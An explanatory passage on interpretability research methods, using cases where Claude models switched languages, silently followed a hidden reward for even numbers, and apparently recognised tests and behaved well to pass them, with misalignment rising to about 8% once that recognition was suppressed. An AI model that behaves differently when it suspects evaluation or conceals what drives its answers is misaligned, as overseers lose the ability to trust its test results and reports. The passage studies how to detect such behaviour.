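A lead becomes a finding in three steps. The search produces a possible explanation, the researcher writes it down along with what would refute it, and then the researcher tests it with new data or an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example involving a failure nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language.

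The researchers began with a natural language autoencoder. In a conversation where the model had switched to Russian, its descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as really being a Russian speaker. The word "vodka" in the conversation was not necessary for the switch, because the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne". The descriptions had also referred to Russian before the word appeared.

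They then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to a foreign language, a different one each time. In each conversation, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. Guessing one of the five languages at random for each conversation would get all five right only once in 3,125 attempts on average.

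This was good evidence that the model represented the language early, but it did not explain why. The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English and left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to detect signs of the user's "real" language. This explanation predicted that the training data contained such examples, so finding none would have counted strongly against it. The researchers searched the data and found matching examples.

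The match makes the explanation much more likely, but a large dataset can contain a fault unrelated to the behaviour. A decisive test would train two versions of the model, one with the faulty examples and one without, and compare how often each switches language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report such a test. Suppose the original model switches on 2% of the relevant prompts. If the version trained without the faulty examples never switched in 300 replies, the result would be unlikely to be luck, because a model with an unchanged rate would do that only 0.2% of the time. If it still switched on about 2%, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

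In another case, the researchers did test their explanation by intervening on the model. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers edited these descriptions so that even numbers carried a penalty. They had the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's activation at a single token.

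This change produced more odd numbers than a random direction did, which would not be expected if the descriptions had nothing to do with the model's choice. The edit contained no mention of odd numbers, so it could not have worked just by making the model more likely to output "odd". The result is limited to an artificial task, and the original behaviour was so sensitive to small details that it did not appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

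An intervention can also show that a reassuring result is false. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. One explanation was that the model recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, and the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. If the rate had stayed at zero, that would have counted against this explanation.

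Once a finding is confirmed, the developer can add it to the list of targeted tests. The test for the language-switching failure is simple and needs no access to activations. The developer sends each new model a fixed set of English prompts and counts the replies in other languages.
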